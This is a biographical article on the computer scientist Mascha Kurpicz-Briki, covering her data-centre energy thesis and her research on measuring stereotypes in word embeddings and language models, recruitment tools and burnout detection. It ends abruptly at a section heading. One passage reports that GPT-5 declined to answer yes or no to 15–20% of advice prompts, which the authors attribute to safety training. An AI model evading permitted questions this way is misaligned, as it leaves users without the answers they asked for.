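# Mascha Kurpicz-Briki: career, research on bias in language models, and public views

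## From data-centre energy to a professorship in Bern

Mascha Kurpicz-Briki is a computer scientist and professor of data engineering at Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) in Switzerland. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that handles human language in text or speech. Much of her research is on the social stereotypes that language software picks up from its training text, and how to measure and reduce them. She also applies NLP to health care, especially mental health. She moved into these subjects after a doctorate on the electricity use of data centres and a few years in industry.

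Little information about her earlier studies is public. According to her old student page, *Mascha Kurpicz*, she did her bachelor's project on agile development and Scrum, methods for running software projects in short cycles, with a research group at the University of Bern. She published as Mascha Kurpicz until 2016.

### The doctoral thesis

Kurpicz-Briki earned her doctorate at the University of Neuchâtel, where she defended her thesis on 20 September 2016. Pascal Felber, a professor there, supervised it with Anita Sobe, who by the time of the defence worked for the consultancy Accenture in Zurich. The faculty authorised printing in October 2016, but the university's repository lists the thesis as Kurpicz-Briki (2017).

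In *Multi-Level Energy Efficiency for Heterogeneous Data Centers*, Kurpicz-Briki (2016) used software to estimate energy consumption from data available on the computer itself, such as how busy its processor is. Operators who want to cut consumption need to know how much each application uses, but a wattmeter at the plug measures the whole server, and no physical meter can measure a single application. Cloud computing makes the problem harder because providers divide a server into virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system), which have no plugs where a meter could be attached. Fitting meters throughout a data centre is also often too expensive.

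Kurpicz-Briki cited a Greenpeace report that put the information and communication sector's share of the world's electricity consumption at 8% in 2015, or more than 2,000 terawatt-hours a year. She also cited a forecast that data centres would use 21% of the sector's electricity in 2017, up from 15% in 2012.

The word "heterogeneous" in the title marks a disagreement with much earlier research, which assumed that all the servers in a data centre are alike. Real data centres mix generations and makes of hardware, and the same job can then consume quite different amounts depending on where it runs. Kurpicz-Briki illustrated this with a calculation that she ran on two machines. One drew about 72 watts and the other about 80, so the first looks thriftier. But power is only the rate of consumption at a given moment. The energy a job uses, when power is constant, is

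E = P × T,

where P is the power in watts, T the running time in seconds and E the energy in joules. The 72-watt machine needed 3,390 joules to finish and the 80-watt machine only 1,810. Dividing energy by power gives running times of roughly 47 and 23 seconds. An operator who sent the job to whichever server drew fewer watts would have used almost twice the energy.

The relationship between processor load and power also varies between machines. On a simple 48-core machine, power rose linearly as Kurpicz-Briki loaded more cores, provided that she assigned the work to them by hand. On an Intel i3, which has two physical cores but appears to software to have four, power rose until two were busy and then hardly changed. On a six-core AMD machine, power swung sharply under constant load because the hardware slowed part of the work at 70 degrees to prevent overheating. Any formula that estimates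 power from load has to account for such behaviour.

The thesis divides the data centre into three layers. The top layer is the data centre as a whole, where the practical questions are where to place a job and how to charge for it. Kurpicz-Briki first compared several types of machine on tasks that stressed the processor, the memory or the disk, and on a realistic cloud application. Some machines were more efficient at disk-heavy work and others at processor-heavy work, so no single efficiency ranking of servers applies to every kind of work.

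She and her colleagues then developed EPAVE (Energy-Proportional Accounting in VM-based Environments), a model for dividing energy costs among virtual machines. It separates dynamic costs, which depend on the work done, from static costs, which accrue even when nothing is running. Studies she reviewed found that idle consumption can exceed half of a server's total and that air conditioning can take a third of a data centre's power, yet many earlier models left such costs out. EPAVE is meant to cover all the equipment the provider operates, including cooling and network links. The thesis works through cases such as a customer who reserves processor cores but underuses them.

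A companion tool, PowerIndex, accounts for differences in hardware. It profiles a virtual machine's energy consumption on one type of server and estimates its consumption on another, using tables that convert the load on a reference machine into the expected load on other machines. A provider could then state how much energy a job would use before moving it.

BitWatts belongs to the middle layer, the operating system and the virtual machines. It is a toolkit for building software power meters, and it estimates the power used by each process, or running program. Some Intel processors could already estimate power, but only for the whole processor package. Other researchers had estimated the consumption of a virtual machine without looking at what ran inside it. One such system, Joulemeter, assumed that each virtual machine hosted a single application. BitWatts has one power model for the physical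 processor and another for the virtual processors, so it can estimate the share of power used by an application within a virtual machine. The evaluation used standard benchmark programs on an Intel i3 and an Intel Xeon, then spread a larger benchmark over several virtual machines and hosts. Most of the work in the thesis used readings from a physical wattmeter as the reference.

Maxime Colmant was first author of the main BitWatts paper, which he, Kurpicz-Briki and four others presented at the EuroSys conference in Bordeaux in 2015.

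The bottom layer in the thesis is the user's own device, in this case a smartphone. Kurpicz-Briki spent four months, from October 2015 to January 2016, as an intern in Cambridge at ARM Research, part of the British chip designer ARM. She collected power traces from mobile applications and studied how uneven demand affects a battery. Sudden peaks can shorten the time a charge lasts, even when average consumption is the same. She examined whether the peaks could be smoothed with a capacitor, which stores a small charge and releases it quickly. To calculate the effect, she adapted an existing battery model that takes its parameters from the manufacturer's data sheet, whereas several competing models needed experiments on physical batteries of each type. She describes this work modestly, writing that she "tried to extend" the battery life of recent phones.

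Most of this research was part of ParaDIME, a European project to reduce the energy consumption of data centres by combining new hardware and software. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center led the project, with partners in Belgium, Germany and Switzerland. Neuchâtel was responsible for the programmer's side, and Kurpicz-Briki's main contribution was to show how much energy an application consumes.

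### Industry, and the move to BFH

After her doctorate, she worked in industry for a few years, in open-source engineering, cloud computing and analytics, according to her BFH staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Mascha Kurpicz-Briki*. She also led various IT projects in those years, according to the journalist Markus Back in *Künstliche Intelligenz wird die gesamte Gesellschaft verändern*, an undated interview with her and her BFH colleague Erik Graf. Neither source names an employer.

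Her published biographies also omit the date of her appointment at BFH, but it falls between September 2016, when she was still a doctoral student, and 2020. She spent "a few years" in industry after her doctorate. The speaker biography for the 2020 Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), a conference at the Swiss technical university EPFL, already gives her title as professor. In it, the organisers describe her as investigating "how to make the digital society ethical and fair", which is the earliest dated sign of her present interests.

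Her publications show the same break. A database list of her work, *Mascha Kurpicz-Briki*, has 30 entries between 2014 and 2025. The eight up to 2018 all concern energy and power. Even the 2018 entries date back to her time at Neuchâtel, since she had already submitted one of the two articles, on EPAVE and PowerIndex, when she finished her thesis. The list has nothing for 2019 and two papers for 2020, one on public interest in Swiss COVID-19 contact-tracing apps as seen in online searches, and the other on origin and gender bias in German and French word embeddings. None of the 22 titles from 2020 onwards is about energy.

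A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns it from the other words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. A language model is a program trained on text to predict words, so it can score sentences or produce new ones. Both pick up patterns in the text, including ones that nobody would choose to teach. In this research, bias means a systematic, stereotypical association between a social group and a trait or role, such as linking women with nursing and men with engineering.

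Kurpicz-Briki does not explain why she changed field, either in her conversation with Back or in SocietyByte's *Women in AI and Data Science* (2026), a later interview about women in the profession. The change came between her thesis and 2020, a period that included her years in industry. She kept some interest in her earlier subject. When Back asked about the energy needed to store so much data, she replied that machine learning can itself help to save electricity in data centres, and mentioned placing particular workloads on particular physical computers, which is the problem her thesis begins with.

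### The research group and the lab

In July 2021 BFH set up a research group called Applied Machine Intelligence within its Institute for Data Applications and Security. BFH (2021) named Graf and Kurpicz-Briki as its leaders. Graf had been chief scientific officer of Cortical.io, a company that sells software for searching and analysing text, according to BFH's *Prof. Dr. Erik Graf*.

The group builds machine-learning applications with companies, other researchers and non-profit organisations, and it listed digital ethics and fairness among its areas of expertise from the start. Several of its projects began before the group existed. One looked for signs of burnout in text, and another dealt with inclusive language in job advertisements. A third produced a research assistant for lawyers who work on medical insurance. BFH reported a speed gain of up to ten times, but its announcement did not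 describe how this was measured.

Sources disagree about her rank in the group:

| Source | Date | Her title in the group |
|---|---|---|
| BFH announcement | July 2021 | joint leadership with Graf |
| AMLD speaker biography | 2022 | deputy lead |
| University of Bern faculty page | undated, online in February 2026 | co-lead |
| SocietyByte author note | March 2026 | deputy head |
| BFH staff profile | online in July 2026 | deputy lead |

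"Deputy" is better supported than "co-lead". It is her employer's term and the most recent one, AMLD was already using it in 2022, and BFH lists Graf as the group's head of research. "Co-lead" comes from the University of Bern's *Prof. Dr. Mascha Kurpicz-Briki*, which uses it for her role in both the research group and BFH's Generative AI Lab, and it is accurate at least for the lab.

The lab grew out of the research group. BFH's *Support of Bern University of Applied Sciences* (2024) presented it in March 2024 as a service for small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and public authorities that want to use generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or music). Kurpicz-Briki leads the work on language models, and Souhir Ben Souissi, a specialist in deep learning, leads the work on multimedia models. By then Kurpicz-Briki had also written a book for general readers, *More than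 a Chatbot*. Her stated aim for the lab was to bring research knowledge into the Swiss economy, a more commercial purpose than the one in her 2020 biography. She also continued her research on fairness, including work for BIAS, a European project on AI in recruitment.

Both universities describe her approach as "augmented intelligence", the principle that software should support human judgement and not replace it. A program built this way might mark passages in a document that deserve attention and leave the decision to a lawyer or a therapist. Kurpicz-Briki told Back that in the early years developers had neglected how people and machines would work together, because they had always assumed that the machine would replace the person. She also wanted it settled who was responsible for what, since otherwise people could say that the machine had decided and nobody would be to blame.

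### Teaching and other duties

She told Back that she also covers "Digital Ethics and Fairness" in the bachelor's programme in computer science, and that she opens with the ten worst cases of recent years. One is a passport-photo machine whose software told people of Asian origin to open their eyes wider. The class then discusses what a data engineer is responsible for, and some students say they had not known they had any such responsibility.

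Data engineering, the subject of her chair, means collecting, storing and preparing data so that others can analyse it or train models on it. At BFH it began as a specialisation within computer science and is now a separate bachelor's degree. Kurpicz-Briki does not run the degree. Graf was instrumental in building it up, and Jürgen Vogel took over as its head on 1 August 2026 (BFH, 2026).

According to BFH's September 2025 organisation chart for its School of Engineering and Computer Science, she is responsible for the school's development, sits on its management and its directorate, and is a representative of the lecturers. Roger Filliger has since replaced Raoul Waldburger as the school's director, so the chart may no longer match her duties exactly. She has also represented the school in a BFH-wide group on "humane digital transformation", according to BFH's *Der Mensch muss bei grundlegenden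 Entscheiden involviert sein* (2023), a magazine interview with her and the architecture professor Katharina Lindenberg.

Her page at the University of Bern, a separate institution, lists her as a professor at BFH, gives a BFH e-mail address, and mentions no professorship at the university.

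## Tests for stereotypes in word embeddings and language models

Most of the available tests for stereotypes had been designed for English. In her 2020 paper on word embeddings, Kurpicz-Briki applied a well-known one, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), to German and French. Much of her group's later work adapts the same idea to other languages and newer kinds of model.

### How WEAT works

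WEAT copies the design of a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, with two categories sharing each response key. If they sort faster when women's names share a key with family words than with career words, psychologists infer that the participants associate women with family.

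Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published WEAT in 2017. It uses the closeness of word vectors in place of reaction times, which word embeddings don't have. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024), a technical report by Kurpicz-Briki and three colleagues at BFH, gives the formulas.

The test needs four word lists. Two target lists, X and Y, might hold male and female first names. Two attribute lists, A and B, hold opposing ideas, such as career and family. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close the words are: it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each target word w then receives a score:

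s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B).

A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size, d, compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A large d could arise by chance, so WEAT adds a permutation test. A program pools the target words and divides them into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the difference between the groups is at least as large as the original one. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

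Suppose that two Swiss names score 0.10 and 0.06 on pleasant versus unpleasant words, and two foreign names score −0.02 and −0.06. The group means are 0.08 and −0.04, which differ by 0.12. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.063, so d is about 1.9. But four names can form only six such splits, and one of the six, the original, reaches a difference of 0.12. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, and the result is not significant. With two names on each side it never could be. Four on each side are the minimum, since they allow 70 splits. (The 2024 report prints the rule with "greater than" in place of "at least as large", which would make p zero here.)

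When the target lists are equally long, d also cannot exceed 2. The group means then lie the same distance g above and below the overall mean, so they differ by 2g. The standard deviation of all the scores is at least g, so d is at most 2g/g = 2.

### German and French, 2020

The 2020 study used fastText embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Newer models compute a different vector for a word in each context, so the results apply to an earlier generation of software.

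Kurpicz-Briki replaced the American names in the original tests with the most common names in the German- and French-speaking parts of Switzerland, as she explains in *Social stereotypes in pre-trained language models*. She found bias by origin and by gender in both languages. The test of male and female names against career and family words gave a clear result in German and a partial one in French. Two other English tests, which pair men with mathematics or science and women with the arts, gave no significant result in either language.

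She then wrote two German tests of her own. One compared male and female words with the five fields of study in Switzerland that had the most women and the five that had the fewest. The other used 18th-century stereotypes that linked men with reason and women with emotion. Both gave strong results. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings*, list effect sizes of 1.74 for fields of study and 1.43 for the historical stereotypes. The effect sizes for the translated mathematics and science tests were only 0.23 and 0.11.

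Kurpicz-Briki concluded that stereotypes take different forms in different languages, presumably for cultural reasons. Translation could also explain the differences, since a translated word list is never quite the same test. However, Anne Lauscher and Goran Glavaš had translated some words differently and also found no significant result for mathematics and science in German. Another difficulty is that the fields-of-study result reflects a real imbalance in enrolment. Kurpicz-Briki was concerned that software might treat this imbalance as a fact about men and women and reinforce it.

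Grammatical gender makes such scores harder to interpret. In German, French and Italian, every noun has a gender and the words around it agree with it, so its vector can end up closer to male or female words for purely grammatical reasons. A method in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (2022) reduced this grammatical signal by an average effect size of 1.3 in those three languages, a large reduction given that the social effects above range from 0.11 to 1.74. According to *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), earlier work on German found that gender marking drives the measured bias more than social stereotypes do.

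Kurpicz-Briki dealt with part of the problem in the Italian tests of her next study. She and her co-author chose career words that can refer to either sex, and they repeated one test with masculine and feminine forms of the same adjective. The result was significant each time, but changing that one word moved the effect size between 0.31 and 1.18. They did not correct for nouns like *matematica* (feminine) and *calcolo* (masculine), whose gender matters in a test that compares school subjects with male and female words.

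### Italian, Swedish and Swiss names, 2021

Her co-author was Tomaso Leoni, an intern at BFH from a computer science secondary school in Bern. They extended the four English tests to Italian and Swedish. With the 2020 results added, the picture was uneven:

| Test | German | French | Italian | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local and foreign names, pleasant and unpleasant words | bias | bias | bias | bias |
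| Male and female names, career and family words | bias | partial | bias | none found |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | none found | none found | bias (p = 0.04995) | bias |
| Science and arts, male and female words | none found | none found | none found | bias |

Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni took the first row as a sign that bias by origin is universal. That is a bold reading, because the tests concern very different groups of people. Their Swedish list of foreign names combined Afghan, Indian and Syrian names, such as Muhammad and Fatima. For Italian, they had no official data and used the most-clicked foreign names on a baby-name website, including Kevin, Jennifer and William. They suggested that the Swedish embeddings showed no link between women and family because more mothers work full-time in Sweden (83%) than in Italy (34.8%). They also cited other studies that had found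 gendered occupations in Swedish embeddings.

One test compared 16 common German-Swiss names, such as Peter and Ursula, with 16 names from Kosovo, North Macedonia and Turkey, such as Egzon and Mehmet. In the German embeddings, the Swiss names were closer to pleasant words (d = 1.03, p = 0.00192). Two further tests, one with men's names and one with women's, used words about work and money, including the German for "salary", "unemployed" and "welfare". Both showed a significant difference. SocietyByte's *When Mehmet and Peter are not the same* (2021) presents these results for general readers and adds that the effect on software is "not yet fully understood".

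Until then Kurpicz-Briki had assembled new word lists by hand. She and Leoni proposed a method, BiasWords, to find them automatically. It starts from lists in existing tests, collects the 20 nearest neighbours of each word, and discards those that are the wrong part of speech or spelling variants. After some manual cleaning, the researchers drew new lists at random from the remaining words and tested them with WEAT.

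Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni published three sets with significant results. One paired engineering subjects with male words, and subjects such as horse medicine with female words. Another was based on the science and arts test, which had shown no significant bias in German. The sets are rough, and one "female" list includes the German word for boys. They also do not report how many random draws they made to find the three sets, so readers cannot tell how often the method finds a significant set by chance. They called the work a proof of concept.

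Several effect sizes in the 2021 study do not fit its stated formula. The lists in these tests are equally long, so no value should exceed 2, but the study reports 3.08 and 3.14 for the two Italian tests of career and family words, 3.74 for the Swedish one and 2.17 for one of the BiasWords sets. It also reports an effect size of 0.02 with p = 0.00026 for men's names and work, although random splits of 16 names would typically give effects of about 0.5 in either direction. The online article has no correction or link to code for the calculation, so the cause is unknown. The figures for the main test of Swiss names are consistent with each other.

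The two researchers also ran five tests on Romansh, a Swiss national language that 0.5% of the population named as a main language in 2013. Only one test found statistically significant bias. They argued that embeddings of regional languages contain less bias because the training text is scarce and probably narrow in subject. The Romansh Wikipedia had 3,695 articles, compared with about 2.5 million in German. But when a word appears only a few times in the training text, its vector is unreliable, and that noise can hide a real association. The other four results are therefore poor evidence that bias is low.

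Later research suggests a way to separate the two explanations. *AmchiBias* (2026) measured stereotypes about groups in Goa in English and in Konkani, an Indian language. Unlike the Romansh study, it also separately measured how well each model handled the language. The model with the best Konkani score, 91.4%, had the lowest average bias score, 49.2%, where 50% is chance. Poor Konkani could not explain that result, and *AmchiBias* attributes it to missing cultural knowledge.

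Tests can also miss small effects in languages with plenty of text. In an experiment in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a sentence asserting that common stereotypes are true raised the bias scores of all ten models in English and nine in French. A permutation test detected the change in only four models in English and one in French.

### From words to sentences

WEAT suits embeddings with one vector per word. In Google's BERT and later models, a word's vector depends on its context, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The 2024 BIAS Detection Framework, part of the BIAS project, is an open-source collection of methods for such models. It covers WEAT and three successors, and its planned languages include German, Dutch, Icelandic, Norwegian, Turkish and Italian.

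The first successor puts each WEAT word into a nearly empty sentence, such as "This is" followed by the word. It then compares the sentence vectors using WEAT's formulas.

The second, the log probability bias score, uses BERT's training task of guessing hidden words. The program hides the first word of "He is a programmer" and records the probability that the model gives to "he". Because a model may favour "he" everywhere, the program also hides "programmer" and records the probability again. The association is

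log(probability with "programmer" visible / probability with "programmer" hidden).

If the first probability were 0.6 and the second 0.4, the association would be log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive value means "programmer" makes "he" more likely. This method had found bias in BERT that WEAT missed. It is harder to use in languages with more complex grammar, where a fixed sentence pattern soon produces errors, so Puttick and colleagues began with bare word pairs. They acknowledged that the pairs are not complete sentences and suggested using the scores to support other measurements.

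CrowS-Pairs, the third method, replaces templates with 1,508 pairs of English sentences that crowd workers wrote. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention. For example, one might claim that fat people are never attractive, and the other that thin people never are. For each sentence, the program hides the shared words one at a time and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives them. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher total, so a model with no tendency either way would score about 50.

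Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki applied the sentence version of WEAT to a German BERT model. They reused the 2020 lists and added new ones from a workshop with specialists in recruitment, law and machine learning.

| Word lists | fastText: d (p) | German BERT: d (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of study and gender | 1.74 (<0.001) | 0.58 (0.005) |
| 18th-century stereotypes | 1.43 (0.002) | 0.98 (<0.001) |
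| Mathematics, arts and gender | 0.23 (0.65) | −0.04 (0.594) |
| Science, arts and gender | 0.11 (0.83) | −0.36 (0.98) |
| Productivity and age | 0.91 (0.023) | 0.99 (<0.001) |
| Productivity and gender | 1.10 (0.002) | 0.55 (<0.001) |
| Hobbies and gender | 1.46 (0.003) | 1.11 (<0.001) |

The two models agree on which lists show bias. Shared training text may be part of the reason, as Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki acknowledged.

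They also acknowledged a deeper problem: these tests examine a model's internal representations, while harm occurs when someone uses the model, for instance to rank job applicants. Studies they reviewed found only a very limited correlation between bias in the representations and bias in use. One study, on German, found that a model with no measured bias could produce biased output even after further training on data that the same measure rated as unbiased. They concluded that a WEAT-type score "can at best be a signal of bias". They relied on such scores because few data sets exist for testing finished applications in languages other than English.

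Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that methods for removing gender bias from embeddings mostly cover it up, so a better test score may not mean a fairer model. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni accepted this point in 2021, citing evidence that correcting the application can work better than correcting its embeddings. They recommended separate measures for each language and type of bias. The BIAS project also addresses bias among the people and organisations that use the software.

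### What counts as bias

Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers studying bias in language technology often fail to explain what they mean by "bias". *A systematic review of bias detection methods* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025), which covers languages other than English, found the same fault in the work it surveyed. Kurpicz-Briki was the last listed of its seven authors, who included specialists in law, sociology and gender studies.

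They searched for research since 2016 on 51 official languages of Europe and related regions. At least three of them, from different disciplines, read each of 35 papers in full, and they kept 32. Nearly all the methods in these papers derive from WEAT, CrowS-Pairs or a 2016 method for identifying a gender direction among the vectors. The 2016 method counts any departure from gender neutrality as bias, while WEAT and CrowS-Pairs test for particular harmful stereotypes.

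The review defines "diversity bias" as the unfair treatment of individuals, favourable or unfavourable, mainly on grounds that EU law protects, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. Puttick and colleagues extended the definition to groups without legal protection, such as single parents, and to people who face discrimination on several grounds at once. This is a clear answer to Blodgett, but it moves the concept further from the tests, because the definition concerns how someone treats a person, while WEAT measures angles between vectors.

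### Asking GPT models for advice

Companies such as OpenAI do not let outsiders inspect the vectors in their main models, so researchers have to test the models' answers. Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o this way in *Measuring Bias in German Prompts to GPT Models Using Contact Hypothesis* (2025). The contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954, holds that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under suitable conditions. Chahat Raj and colleagues had based English prompts on it for *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (2024).

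Each prompt asks for advice, such as whether to work on a project with students from a certain country. Some prompts mention no earlier contact with the group, some describe a good experience and some a bad one. The model must answer yes or no. Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki counted "yes" as unbiased and "no" as biased.

For the German version they chose countries from migration statistics for Switzerland, Germany and Austria. GPT-4o translated the templates and a native speaker corrected them. They wrote "students from Serbia" in place of "Serbian students" to avoid changing adjective endings. The list has 21 entries, but Serbia appears twice. The table gives the number of biased answers, out of 624 English and 609 German prompts in each condition:

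| Model | No contact: English / German | Good contact: English / German | Bad contact: English / German |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 64 / 30 |
| GPT-4 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 58 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 9 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 26 |

Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki concluded that German prompts produce more bias, especially after bad contact. That holds for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 gave more than twice as many biased answers in English as in German after bad contact. The English and German prompts also named different groups. The English ones kept the nationalities of the original data set, such as Dominican and Salvadoran, so the gap could come from the groups as well as the language.

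The scoring is also debatable. If a user describes bad experiences with some students and asks whether to work with them, the model may answer "no" because of the experiences and not the nationality. The design lacks a control group without a foreign nationality, which would help to separate the two. For the same reason, the near-absence of "no" after good contact is weak evidence that such prompts reduce prejudice in a model.

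*Extending the Contact Hypothesis* (Ikae, Rafnsdóttir and colleagues, 2026) kept this scoring rule and added Icelandic, the topic of religion, and the models GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5. GPT-5 gave no biased answers on nationality in German, but it answered neither yes nor no to 15% to 20% of the prompts. In Icelandic, 17% of its answers on nationality after bad contact were biased. Kurpicz-Briki and her co-authors interpreted the evasive answers as caution from safety training. They also reported that good contact reliably reduces bias, but their figures contain exceptions. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's rate of biased answers on religion in German was 6.7% both with good contact and with none, and 5.2% after bad contact.

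The study also ranks nationalities. Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq drew the most biased answers in German, at 8% to 10%. These figures do not match the results by model. The country rates average almost 5% and the rates for the five models about 2%, although both are meant to summarise the same answers. The ranking is uncertain until the group explains the difference.

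## Studies in recruitment and health care

Besides testing models, Kurpicz-Briki has studied recruitment and health care through interviews, workshops and texts in which people describe their own lives. Most of these studies are small, and several concern software that was still in development.

### The BIAS project

The largest is BIAS, short for "Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market", which is funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, under grant 101070468. The grant is worth €4.7 million, according to Leiden University's *Horizon Europe funding for eLaw on project BIAS to mitigate diversity biases* (2022). The Norwegian University of Science and Technology coordinates the nine partners. Kurpicz-Briki leads the technical work package, which is responsible for the project's prototype software, according to SwissCore's *Fighting Bias in AI Tools for Recruitment*.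 Other partners cover law, fieldwork and training.

By June 2023 the partners had interviewed 70 personnel managers and AI developers in seven countries, including Switzerland. Rigotti, Puttick and colleagues reported in *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market* that most of them liked the idea of AI in recruitment but worried about its use in managing staff. The interviewees had no common understanding of fairness, though they wanted human oversight and transparency. In a separate survey of workers, most of the early respondents had a fairly negative view of AI in the labour market. Rigotti and colleagues did not separate the managers' answers from the developers', so readers cannot tell whether the two groups agree. Interviews of this kind also record opinions about discrimination and cannot measure how much of it occurs.

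The partners then ran two rounds of workshops with personnel staff, AI specialists, NGOs and others. Researchers also observed workplaces in Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Türkiye, according to CORDIS's *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, the European Commission's summary of the project up to April 2025. The summary doesn't give the number of people who took part, but CORDIS lists targets of 4,000 survey responses, 365 fieldwork interviews and 490 workshop participants. The partners intended the same people to attend both rounds of workshops, and the workshop target counts them twice, so it amounts to about 245 individuals.

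The project was due to end on 31 October 2026, according to BFH's *BIAS*, but no final report was public by early December. The partners had said in the 2025 summary that their most significant results would come later. Crowdhelix's *Tackling Bias in AI Recruitment* (2026), the programme for an event on 30 June 2026, gives some idea of these results. Kurpicz-Briki was to present the technical work, and Soumya Kanti Datta of the company Digiotouch was to demonstrate an "agentic" recruitment platform, which can carry out several steps by itself. The partners had also produced a free online course. The platform was still a proof of concept, and the programme includes no figures for how well it works.

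### The Debiaser and its successor

Kurpicz-Briki, her BFH colleague Alexandre Puttick and two researchers from Leiden presented a plan for the project's main tool, the Debiaser, at a workshop in Winterthur in June 2023. The tool was meant to detect and reduce bias in software that picks applicants for first interviews. It would measure stereotypes in the underlying language model, show which words had influenced a decision, and suggest new wording for passages likely to lead to unfair treatment.

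One part of the later prototype works quite differently from a language model. Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Paradigms*, describe an engine that uses case-based reasoning, a method that decides a new case by looking up similar old ones. It stores past applicants of one company together with the decision on each. For a new applicant, it calculates a similarity to every stored one:

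S(X, Y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is the similarity of the two people on one feature, such as education, and each w is the weight of that feature. Suppose that education has a weight of 0.6 and experience 0.4. Two applicants with identical education (1) and half-similar experience (0.5) would then have a similarity of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The engine retrieves about ten of the closest cases, combines their decisions, and proposes "Shortlist", "Longlist" or "Negative".

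The weights came from workshops and surveys with the company's personnel staff. Other design features respond to complaints from the BIAS workshops, where participants tried mock recruitment tools. They worried, for example, that software treats unusual candidates as noise. They also worried that one program would exclude the same kind of person everywhere, whereas several human assessors might offset each other's prejudices. The engine therefore reports a "certainty", which falls as the retrieved cases become less similar to the applicant, so that a recruiter can look more closely at someone with few similar cases.

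This certainty, however, measures how familiar a case is, not whether the decision is right. If a company has unfairly rejected ten similar people, the engine will propose "Negative" for the eleventh with high certainty. Puttick and colleagues acknowledged that the engine depends on past decisions that may be unfair. They also noted that features the personnel staff rated highly, such as university, district and foreign languages, could stand in for protected traits like ethnic origin. To check for this, they proposed training a second program to guess the protected trait from the application data and seeing whether it does better than chance.

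*Shifting Paradigms* is a position paper. It mainly argues that developers should settle what the people affected mean by fairness before choosing a formula for it, an approach called value sensitive design. The paper includes no trial in which recruiters used the engine, so it cannot show that the approach leads to fairer hiring.

### Active sourcing in Swiss companies

From April 2023 to March 2024, Kurpicz-Briki worked with Caroline Straub of BFH's business school on "active sourcing", in which recruiters search for people who have not applied for a job. Straub interviewed ten headhunters and company recruiters, and writes in SocietyByte's *Active Sourcing Tools in Switzerland* (2024) that all of them used LinkedIn Recruiter. They found it useful for office jobs such as IT and marketing, but less so for health care and manual work, where fewer people have profiles. They mainly complained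 that its keyword search misses suitable people whose profiles are incomplete.

Most of the recruiters had noticed that male profiles came up more often. Straub said this was why 60% of direct approaches went to men and 40% to women. The split is hard to interpret without knowing the share of women in those occupations. In a field where 20% of workers are women, 40% would be high. The recruiters suspected that men and women use different keywords, but the study did not test this.

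Kurpicz-Briki tested two products by varying the input and comparing the output. The first extracts information from application documents. She found no significant difference between men's and women's applications, but warned that the test needed more data and did not cover the step that matches people to jobs. The second was ChatGPT, in which she found bias. She did not specify the kind of bias or the size of the effect, and said that a scientific article would follow.

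### Burnout in online posts

Kurpicz-Briki's health research began with burnout, a syndrome that the World Health Organization attributes to chronic workplace stress. Clinicians usually assess it with questionnaires, but some people hide their symptoms and others always choose the extreme answers. Free text might avoid these problems, but reading it takes a lot of time. *BurnoutWords*, an early attempt by Nath and Kurpicz-Briki to automate the reading, used 216 interview extracts and classified about 80% correctly.

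In 2022 she and three colleagues turned to the online forum Reddit, where they could collect far more text. They searched for "burnout" and its spelling variants, discarded posts about tyres and video games, and manually selected 352 first-person accounts of burnout at work or in education. For comparison, they took 13,216 posts from forums on other subjects and 979 from a forum on depression.

Their program counted how often each post used the 500 most common words. They trained up to 20 simple models, each on the same 246 burnout posts and a different set of ordinary posts. The program flagged a post if enough of the models classified it as a burnout post.

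Free Malaysia Today's *How AI is helping detect burnout* (2022) reported a success rate of about 93% and quoted Kurpicz-Briki as saying that the technique "effectively detects burnout". The 93% is recall, the share of burnout posts that the program found. Precision, the share of flagged posts that really were about burnout, was much lower. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

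The best version had an F1 of 0.43, which implies a precision of about 28%. In the test set of 4,071 posts, it would have found about 99 of the 106 posts about burnout and wrongly flagged some 250 others. Kurpicz-Briki and her colleagues accepted false alarms in order to miss fewer people, which is reasonable if a professional checks every case.

The comparison posts were a bigger weakness. Many came from forums on jokes, books or personal finance, so a program could do well just by recognising talk about work and stress. A separate test against the depression posts was harder, with accuracy of 84% at best. Nobody in the study had a confirmed diagnosis. The Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the work, cautioned in *Show me your posts, and I'll tell you if you're burned out* that the results needed checking on real cases.

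### From online posts to survey answers

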